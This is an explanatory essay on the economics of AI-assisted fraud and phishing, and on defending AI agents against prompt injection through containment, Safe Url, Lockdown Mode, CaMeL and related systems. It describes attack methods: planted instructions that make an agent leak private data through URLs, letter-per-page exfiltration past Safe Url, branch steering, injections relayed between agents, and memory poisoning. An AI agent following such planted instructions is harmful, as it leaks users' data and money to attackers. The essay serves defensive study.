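Other studies measure how convincing an email is without sending it. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated about 18,000 emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users. AI models and human volunteers judged the emails, but the Instagram users never received them. These ratings can help compare emails, but a judge has no money at risk and may not share the interests that an email was meant to exploit.

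Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers emails that an AI model had written for them and asked what they would do. All of them knew the emails were simulated phishing. When the model was given only a person's workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. This rose to 43.0% when it was also given their name, their duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant became suspicious because the email mentioned lesson plans, which they didn't use.

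None of these studies measured a loss. Someone who clicks may close the page without entering a password, and the attacker may be unable to use a password he gets. Heiding and colleagues had no good figures for how often a click leads to a profit, so they used rates from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of visitors buy something, depending on the industry. They also assumed that each success would earn $136. At their middle rate of 2.35%, a click is worth about $3.20, and the AI-written emails in the table would earn about 28 cents per recipient, more than twice as much as either of the others. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so their calculation probably overstates the profit.

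### Why stolen money is hard to keep

A criminal who gets into a bank account can order a transfer, but banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud. Herley explains that thieves therefore need money mules, people who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on in a way that can't be reversed, such as through Western Union. Many mules don't know they are working for a thief. A thief can use each mule only once or twice before the banks start reversing the transfers.

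The shortage of mules limits theft even when passwords are plentiful. A thief with 1,000 stolen passwords and ten mules can empty at most about 20 accounts. According to Herley, this would explain reports that stolen bank logins sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

Reversal can work even if the transfer looked completely normal when the thief ordered it, as long as somebody complains before the mule sends the money on. It is therefore especially useful against single-use attacks, which a detector may have no way to recognise in advance.

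Payment limits and delays can also reduce the loss from a fraud that looks normal. Suppose the packaging company caps the first payment to any new bank account at $5,000 and holds it for three days. A false invoice for $30,000 can then cost the company at most $5,000 at first, and nothing if somebody discovers the fraud during the hold. But honest suppliers who change banks also have to wait for their money.

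A three-day hold will not help if the company discovers the fraud a month later. The company needs to use those three days to check the request through a second channel, such as a call to a phone number it already has. Some employees already expect this. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 58 of the 62 comments about how a message had arrived gave the channel as a reason for suspicion. One participant, for example, would have expected a phone call about such a matter.

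Several independent checks can hold off a large number of attempts. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers n defences that each fail with probability p. An attempt succeeds only if all of them fail, so with N independent attempts:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each defence independently fails 10% of the time, an attacker with 1,000 attempts is almost certain to get past two defences. Four defences reduce that chance to about 9.5%, and six reduce it to about 0.1%. A few more defences can therefore offset a large increase in the number of attacks, which is encouraging if AI makes attacks cheap.

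However, Lohn presents this mathematical model as a simplification. It works only if the defences fail independently. If a clerk, her manager and the accounts department all approve a payment because they read the same forged invoice, the company has closer to one defence than three.

### Payments that the victim authorises

Reversal works best when a thief has used somebody else's account. If the fraudster instead persuades the account holder to pay, the bank sees the right customer using the right password and may have no grounds to cancel the payment. Some payments also reach the recipient within seconds, and cryptocurrency transfers usually involve no bank that could reverse them. By the time the victim complains, the mules may have moved the money.

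The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million to a fraud that used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing, but then joined a video call where everyone else was a deepfake that looked and sounded like the finance chief or another colleague. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

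The employee had in effect tried to confirm the request through a second channel, but the attackers had set up that channel. If he had called the finance chief on a number he already had, the attackers would have had to take over that phone line too. Seeing several colleagues on the call may have seemed like several confirmations, but they all came from the same source.

The FBI classes much of this fraud as business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate a business contact to get a payment. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 21,442 such complaints for 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. These figures cover only cases that victims reported, and as far as anyone has shown, most of those cases didn't involve deepfakes.

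Companies are therefore far more attractive targets than the individuals in the earlier example. If a success brings in $129,000 and an attempt costs $50, the attacker breaks even with one success in 2,580 attempts. Even if only one company in 10,000 were a profitable target, T/d would be about 3.9, compared with 500 when a success brought in $1,000. Paying his mules would raise T/d, but he could still afford to research companies by hand. AI can help him write more of these messages, but this kind of fraud was already profitable without it.

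Herley recommends spending less on defending against attacks that criminals would struggle to profit from, but more when criminals are clearly profiting from a type of attack, such as spear-phishing, or a type of target, such as small businesses.

### Teaching a model to recognise fraud

A bank can't hold and check every payment, so it may use a fraud model to choose which ones to stop. The model is a classifier trained on past payments, and it has many of the same weaknesses as an email filter.

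When a bank retrains its fraud model, the correct labels often arrive late. If businesses take a month to notice false invoices, most of the past month's frauds will still be labeled as honest payments. The retrained model may then classify the newest kind of fraud as safe. When the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether that payment was honest.

Fraudsters can also alter the model's input. *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, studied a model that Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, used to detect fake purchases, which dishonest sellers pay for to make their products look popular. The model's input included how often each buyer had recently interacted with products in different categories, such as by adding them to a cart, because fake buyers tend to have unusual interests.

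A fake buyer can disguise himself by browsing more. Let x be the list of his interactions in each category, δ the extra interactions he adds, and f the model's fraud score. His task is to choose δ so that:

f(x + δ) is as low as possible, while δ stays within a fixed limit

In the simplest attack, the buyer finds the category where one added interaction would lower his fraud score most, adds it, and repeats until he reaches the limit or nothing more helps. Guo and colleagues also developed two stronger attacks and tested them on the Taobao model with real transactions. These reduced its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks frauds above honest purchases, from nearly 90% to as low as 20%. The model also used information that a buyer can't easily change, including prices and a score based on past transactions, but the attacks worked without altering any of it.

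When the researchers retrained the model on altered examples from the simplest attack, its average precision stayed above 85.9% against all the attacks they tested and close to 90% on ordinary transactions. This is a good result, but an attack designed later for the retrained model might do better, as later attacks did against many defences for image classifiers.

The attacks also used the model's internal calculations, which a real fraudster would not normally have access to, though he may still get some of the benefit through trial and error. Guo and colleagues found part of a script that visits random products before making a fake purchase, so some sellers were already using a cruder version of the same method.

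Fraudsters who make fake purchases to raise a product's ranking can practise more easily than those attempting a single large theft, because they make many purchases and can see whether the ranking rises. Someone who sends a single false invoice gets less feedback, but may also have less to disguise, because a careful copy of a real invoice can match it in everything but the account number.

### Leaked data cannot be charged back

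Banks can often return stolen money because an account balance is a record they control. But if a company's AI assistant emails a confidential file to an attacker, nobody can make him give it back. He can copy it as soon as it arrives, and the company may never know how many copies exist.

An attacker may not need to turn a stolen file into money. Herley notes that an attacker with no financial motive has often succeeded once he gets access. A spy who wants a company's negotiating plans needs no money mules and has no follow-up costs once he has the plans. The low price of an AI-written message then matters more, because there may be few other costs to deter him. Heiding and colleagues also leave attacks meant to cause disruption out of their estimates, and give the 2016 spear-phishing of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, as an example.

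A company can partly repair some leaks by changing a stolen password or cancelling a card number, and a thief who steals bank logins still has to find money mules to move the funds. But the company can't change a patient's medical history or make a competitor forget the company's prices.

Delays and second-channel checks can still prevent a leak if they come before the data leaves, but they are harder to apply to an assistant that sends information all day. The packaging company can confirm its few changes of bank details by phone. But if its assistant sends 200 emails a day, an employee who spends two minutes checking each one will need six hours and 40 minutes a day.

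## Limiting what a deceived AI agent can do

The packaging company can't have an employee check 200 outgoing emails a day, but it can restrict which addresses its assistant writes to, which files it opens and how much it pays. Such restrictions are called containment, and they hold even after an input has deceived the system. A $2,000 payment limit applies however convincing the fraud is, so it works even if nobody recognises the malicious email.

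Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action that could do harm.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis to work out where ChatGPT needs limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email or a web page. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a defender can stop it by breaking the link between them.

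For the false invoice, the source is incoming mail and the sink is the payment tool. The company could stop the assistant from reading outside mail, but then the assistant couldn't process invoices. It could take away the payment tool and have the assistant prepare payments for a clerk to send. Or it could keep both and allow payments only to accounts already on file. The fraudster could still deceive the assistant, but the payment would be blocked because his account isn't on file.

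Opening a web page is a sink that is easy to overlook, because the agent sends the page's full URL to the website, which usually records it. An attacker can plant an instruction that tells the agent to add the user's email address or another private detail to the end of a URL on the attacker's site and open it. The attacker can then read that detail in the site's records. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that this can happen while the agent loads an image in the background, so the user may see nothing.

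### Safe Url and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's check on such requests is called Safe Url. It works in four steps:

1. A separate crawler builds an index of public web addresses, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations.
2. When the agent is about to open an address on its own, the system looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets.
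4. If it isn't there, the system tells the agent to try another way, or warns the user before anything opens.

The check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the instructions, so it applies equally to new injections. OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but found it too weak, because many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them without thinking.

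Safe Url can also raise false alarms. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then prompts the user to confirm every link to those sites.

A patient attacker may still get some data out. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, discusses using fixed addresses to stand for characters. For example, an attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the index to include them, and get the agent to open them in an order that spells out a password. The post suggests storing copies of pages for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in one session, which would make the trick harder but still allow limited leaks.

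ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits what a deceived agent can do by turning off features such as agent mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. A malicious email can't turn them back on, even if it deceives the model. ChatGPT can still browse, but only through stored copies of pages, so no request reaches an attacker's server. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as an optional setting for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

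In Lockdown Mode, administrators can allow particular apps and particular actions within an app. If the packaging company allowed a payment app, it would need to limit that app separately.

### Three restricted designs

Companies that build their own agents can put the limits into the design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including these three:

- In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot might send a link to the customer's last order or to the password page. Nothing in the order records can mislead the model, because it doesn't read them.
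- In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and write to that one address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, though it can change what the email says.
- In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer. To collect this month's invoices, each of these models answers only yes or no to whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself included wrongly, but it can't order the agent to send other files.

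All three make the agent somewhat less useful. The action selector, for example, can't do anything its designers left off the list, and a fixed plan works poorly when the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, allows more flexible plans and also controls the data that passes through them. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison, who explains CaMeL in his 2025 blog post *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a clerk at the packaging company types, "Pay the latest invoice from our packaging supplier."

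1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: find the latest invoice email, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, which is quarantined: it has no tools and can only return values. The planning model never sees the email or the values.
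4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits its labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules. It then allows the action, refuses it or asks the clerk.

In the false invoice, the fraudster asks the assistant to update the supplier's account number on file before paying. The program has no step that changes that number, and the email can't add one, so the request has no effect.

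The email also contains the fraudster's account number, and the quarantined model extracts it accurately. Willison's original design would have allowed the program to pay that account, because it protected the plan but not the values used in it. CaMeL's labels close this gap if the company has written suitable rules. These are invented ones:

| Value | Where it came from | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
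| Tool to use | The clerk's request | The plan may use the payment tool | Allowed |
| Amount, $1,850 | Outside email | Up to $2,000 may come from an email | Allowed |
| Account number | Outside email | Must come from the supplier file | Stopped |

The planning model could also write a program that takes the account number from the supplier file instead of the email. The payment would then go to the real supplier even if the email gave a different number. If the supplier really had changed banks, the payment might fail until somebody confirmed the new account.

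The company has to choose its rules carefully. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example rule that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would stop every payment whose amount the assistant reads from an emailed invoice. The looser rule in the table lets a fraudster inflate a real supplier's bill to $2,000, but the money would still go to the supplier.

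CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs. CaMeL applies its rules only when the program reaches a particular action, so the program may do a lot of work before its last step is blocked. CaMeLoT can detect the forbidden step at the start and request a different program from the planning model. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring a confirmation before a later step.

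### What the protection costs

Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo suite of office tasks. In later tests, CaMeL stopped the attacks in that suite but failed many ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper proposes.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also reported no successful AgentDojo attacks against CaMeL with any of four models. With one model, CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds per case, compared with 6.3 seconds for an unprotected agent. Much of the extra time went into writing and repairing programs.

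*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's rule checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. The paper also describes a gap in CaMeL's labels. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a line that changes the variable runs. If a secret causes the program to skip that line, the unchanged value reveals something about the secret but carries no label. An attacker can't write the program, so they would need one that happened to contain such a step.

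All of these papers propose rival systems, whose developers had a reason to choose tests that favored them. The scores also vary with the models and settings used. Even so, all of the papers report that CaMeL currently makes an agent much less useful.

The zero on AgentDojo also doesn't apply to every kind of deception. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when Li, Cao and Xiao tested agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Their own system, ToolFence, checks each action against permissions derived from the user's request. It can grant a missing permission after a separate model reviews it.

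| Attack | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in office data (AgentDojo) | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Planted instructions and poisoned memory (ASB) | 45.4% | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Deception spread over a long task (AgentLAB) | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.3% |

In the long tasks, attackers can plant false records that make a harmful action look like a normal next step. Both systems roughly halved the attack success rate, which still leaves substantial risk.

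In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) examined nine collections of prompt-injection tests and found that most cover only a small part of the range of possible attacks. When they altered 40 AgentDojo cases to fill some of the gaps, attacks absent from the original cases succeeded.

### Later versions

Some newer systems try to keep more of the agent's usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) describes one that holds back risky effects while the agent carries on with its task. On open-ended tasks without attacks, the protected agent completed 51.7%, compared with 53.3% for an unprotected agent. When the tasks contained attacks, 1.7% of the attacks succeeded. But the protected agent completed only 37.1% of those tasks, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected one, because later steps often needed a result that the system was holding back.

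CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model can't look at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The planner's programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. With this protection, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models running without it.

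An attacker can still choose which branch of its plan an agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent clicked on it because its plan already included dismissing cookie notices. The click sent the agent to the attacker's website without adding a step to the plan.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into a written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole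 request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the drop was modest with the strongest models, so better planning models may reduce it further.

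### What a payment cap is worth

An invented example shows why even a simple limit can be worth more than a good filter. Suppose each fraudulent email has a 5% chance of deceiving the assistant, and the assistant can pay out $200,000. The expected loss per email, meaning the average over many such emails, is:

expected loss = chance of deception × amount the attacker can take

| Defence | Chance of deception | Amount at risk | Expected loss |
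|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Filter | 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 cap | 5% | $2,000 | $100 |
| Filter and cap | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |

The filter reduces the expected loss to a fifth, and the cap reduces it to a hundredth. If the attacker tests and revises his email beforehand until it passes the filter, the chance of deception goes back to 5%, and the expected loss with the filter alone returns to $10,000. With the cap, the expected loss can't exceed $100, even if he knows exactly where the cap is.

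This holds only if the cap covers the total the assistant can pay out. If it applied to each payment, a deceived assistant could pay $2,000 a hundred times. The company also has some legitimate bills above $2,000, which a person has to approve. If a fraudster asks for $200,000 and the approver approves one in ten such requests, the expected loss is 5% × 10% × $200,000 = $1,000, or ten times the figure in the table.

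### People who approve everything

Defenders can relax a strict limit by asking a person to confirm risky actions, but people get used to saying yes. Li, Cao and Xiao cite evidence from Anthropic that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. Willison worries that CaMeL's users will form the same habit, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

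A careful person can also miss an attack that the confirmation screen doesn't show. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an outgoing email in which an attacker has hidden private data in invisible characters. Checking is even harder when the assistant reads the message aloud.

Confirmation works better if the company asks for it rarely and shows the relevant facts. "This account is not on file, and the number came from an email received today" gives the clerk more reason to telephone the supplier than "Approve payment of $1,850?" does. CaMeL's labels contain the information needed to write the more detailed message.

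### Harm that stays within the limits

A deceived agent can do damage even if it takes only permitted actions. It can pay an inflated bill to a real supplier or send a misleading email to a coworker. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn against exempting internal email from confirmation, because an attacker might have the agent ask a coworker to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert, without any data needing to leave the company.

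The user may also supply the false detail. In Li, Cao and Xiao's test of 285 unauthorised actions, ToolFence's permissions allowed five. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The account number was correctly labelled as coming from the user, but the user had the wrong number.

Labels also depend on deciding whom to trust. If the packaging company trusts email from existing suppliers, it will also trust a fraudster who hijacks a supplier's mailbox. Chang and colleagues point out that stored notes cause a similar problem. An outside email may plant a false rule in an assistant's memory, which the assistant may read weeks later as trusted guidance.

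Summarizing is another weak point, because its only output is text. A quarantined model with no tools can still produce a summary saying that a contract has no cancellation fee when it has one. The hidden text that Barracuda found in an invoice email worked through a summary in this way. A company can link each claim in a summary to its source email, but that helps only readers who follow the links.

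Some tasks need broad access. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company's browser agent works with the same "space, context, and data" as its user, which makes it both useful and worth attacking. In other tasks, the agent has to choose its next step based on outside text. For instance, a user may ask an agent to log in to a website, and the site may tell it to fetch a code from the user's mailbox. An agent that followed a fixed plan and ignored all outside instructions would fail at this task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

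### A flaw in software or a kind of scam

OpenAI compares a deceived agent with an employee who falls for a scam. One objection to this comparison is that prompt injection is a flaw in how language models process text. Willison explains that a model receives its user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and that nobody knows a reliable way to make it follow only the user's instructions. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for something else, such as a customer's name, and the website runs them. Programmers fixed that flaw by passing commands and data to the database separately, so the fix didn't depend on detecting malicious input.

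On this view, training a model to resist manipulation doesn't fix the underlying weakness, which is that a model, like a database, can treat an attacker's text as instructions. A human clerk may be fooled by a stranger's letter, but she still knows it didn't come from her manager. An attacker may also be able to practise on a copy of the model, which isn't possible with a clerk.

OpenAI says the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people play on one another. One example is a workplace email about restructuring. Companies already manage this risk with human employees. A customer-support worker who can give refunds will meet customers who lie or make threats. The company gives the worker rules, but it also uses software to limit refunds because it expects some lies to work. OpenAI advises companies to ask what controls a person in the agent's position should have, and to build those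 for the agent.

CaMeL's separate planner directly addresses the objection where it is strongest, which is when an email changes what the agent sets out to do. But separating instructions from data can't settle every case. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content if the user asked for a summary. And when CaMeL processed the false invoice, the plan was unchanged, but the account number was still false, which is the kind of deception that companies have always had to guard against with people.

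Companies that compare an AI agent to a trusted employee may be too relaxed about its total spending, which needs a tighter limit than the employee's. A clerk who falls for a scam may make a few bad payments before somebody notices. An agent could make hundreds in an hour, and the same email might deceive the agents at every company that uses the same model.

### Detecting the effects

Some deceptions will get past every limit, so the company also needs ways to detect their effects. These can work even when the email itself looked innocent. For example, when ChatGPT creates a small application, OpenAI runs it in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent.

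A decoy credential is a fake password or access key that a company leaves among real ones. Any attempt to log in with it sets off an alarm. False alarms should be rare because no employee or program has any reason to use the decoy, but they can still happen if an AI agent finds it while looking for a way to finish a legitimate task.

Suppose 10 of the 50 passwords in a file are decoys that set off an alarm when used. A thief who steals the file and tries five passwords at random has about a 69% chance of setting off the alarm. If he tries only one, the chance is 20%. A fraudster who wants a single payment never touches the file, so the decoys don't protect against him.

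Once the company knows about an attack, it can also search its logs. The fraudster won't send the false invoice again, but he may have used the same bank account in other emails, or the assistant may have acted on other deceptions unnoticed. The company can look for every payment to that account, every supplier record that changed after an outside email, and every note that an outside email added to the assistant's memory. OpenAI offers business customers logs that show which apps ChatGPT used and what data it shared.

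How much the company can recover depends on how far the attack has got. It can cancel a payment that is still on hold, or ask the bank to reverse one that has gone out. It can replace a stolen password before the thief uses it, and delete a false note before the assistant acts on it. If the assistant has sent a price list to a competitor, the company can check the logs to see which prices leaked, and may be able to change them before its next bid.

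These searches work only if the logs record which input led to each action. CaMeL's interpreter already tracks this for the values in its programs. If a log shows only that the assistant paid $1,850 to an unfamiliar account, someone has to read through the mail to find out why.
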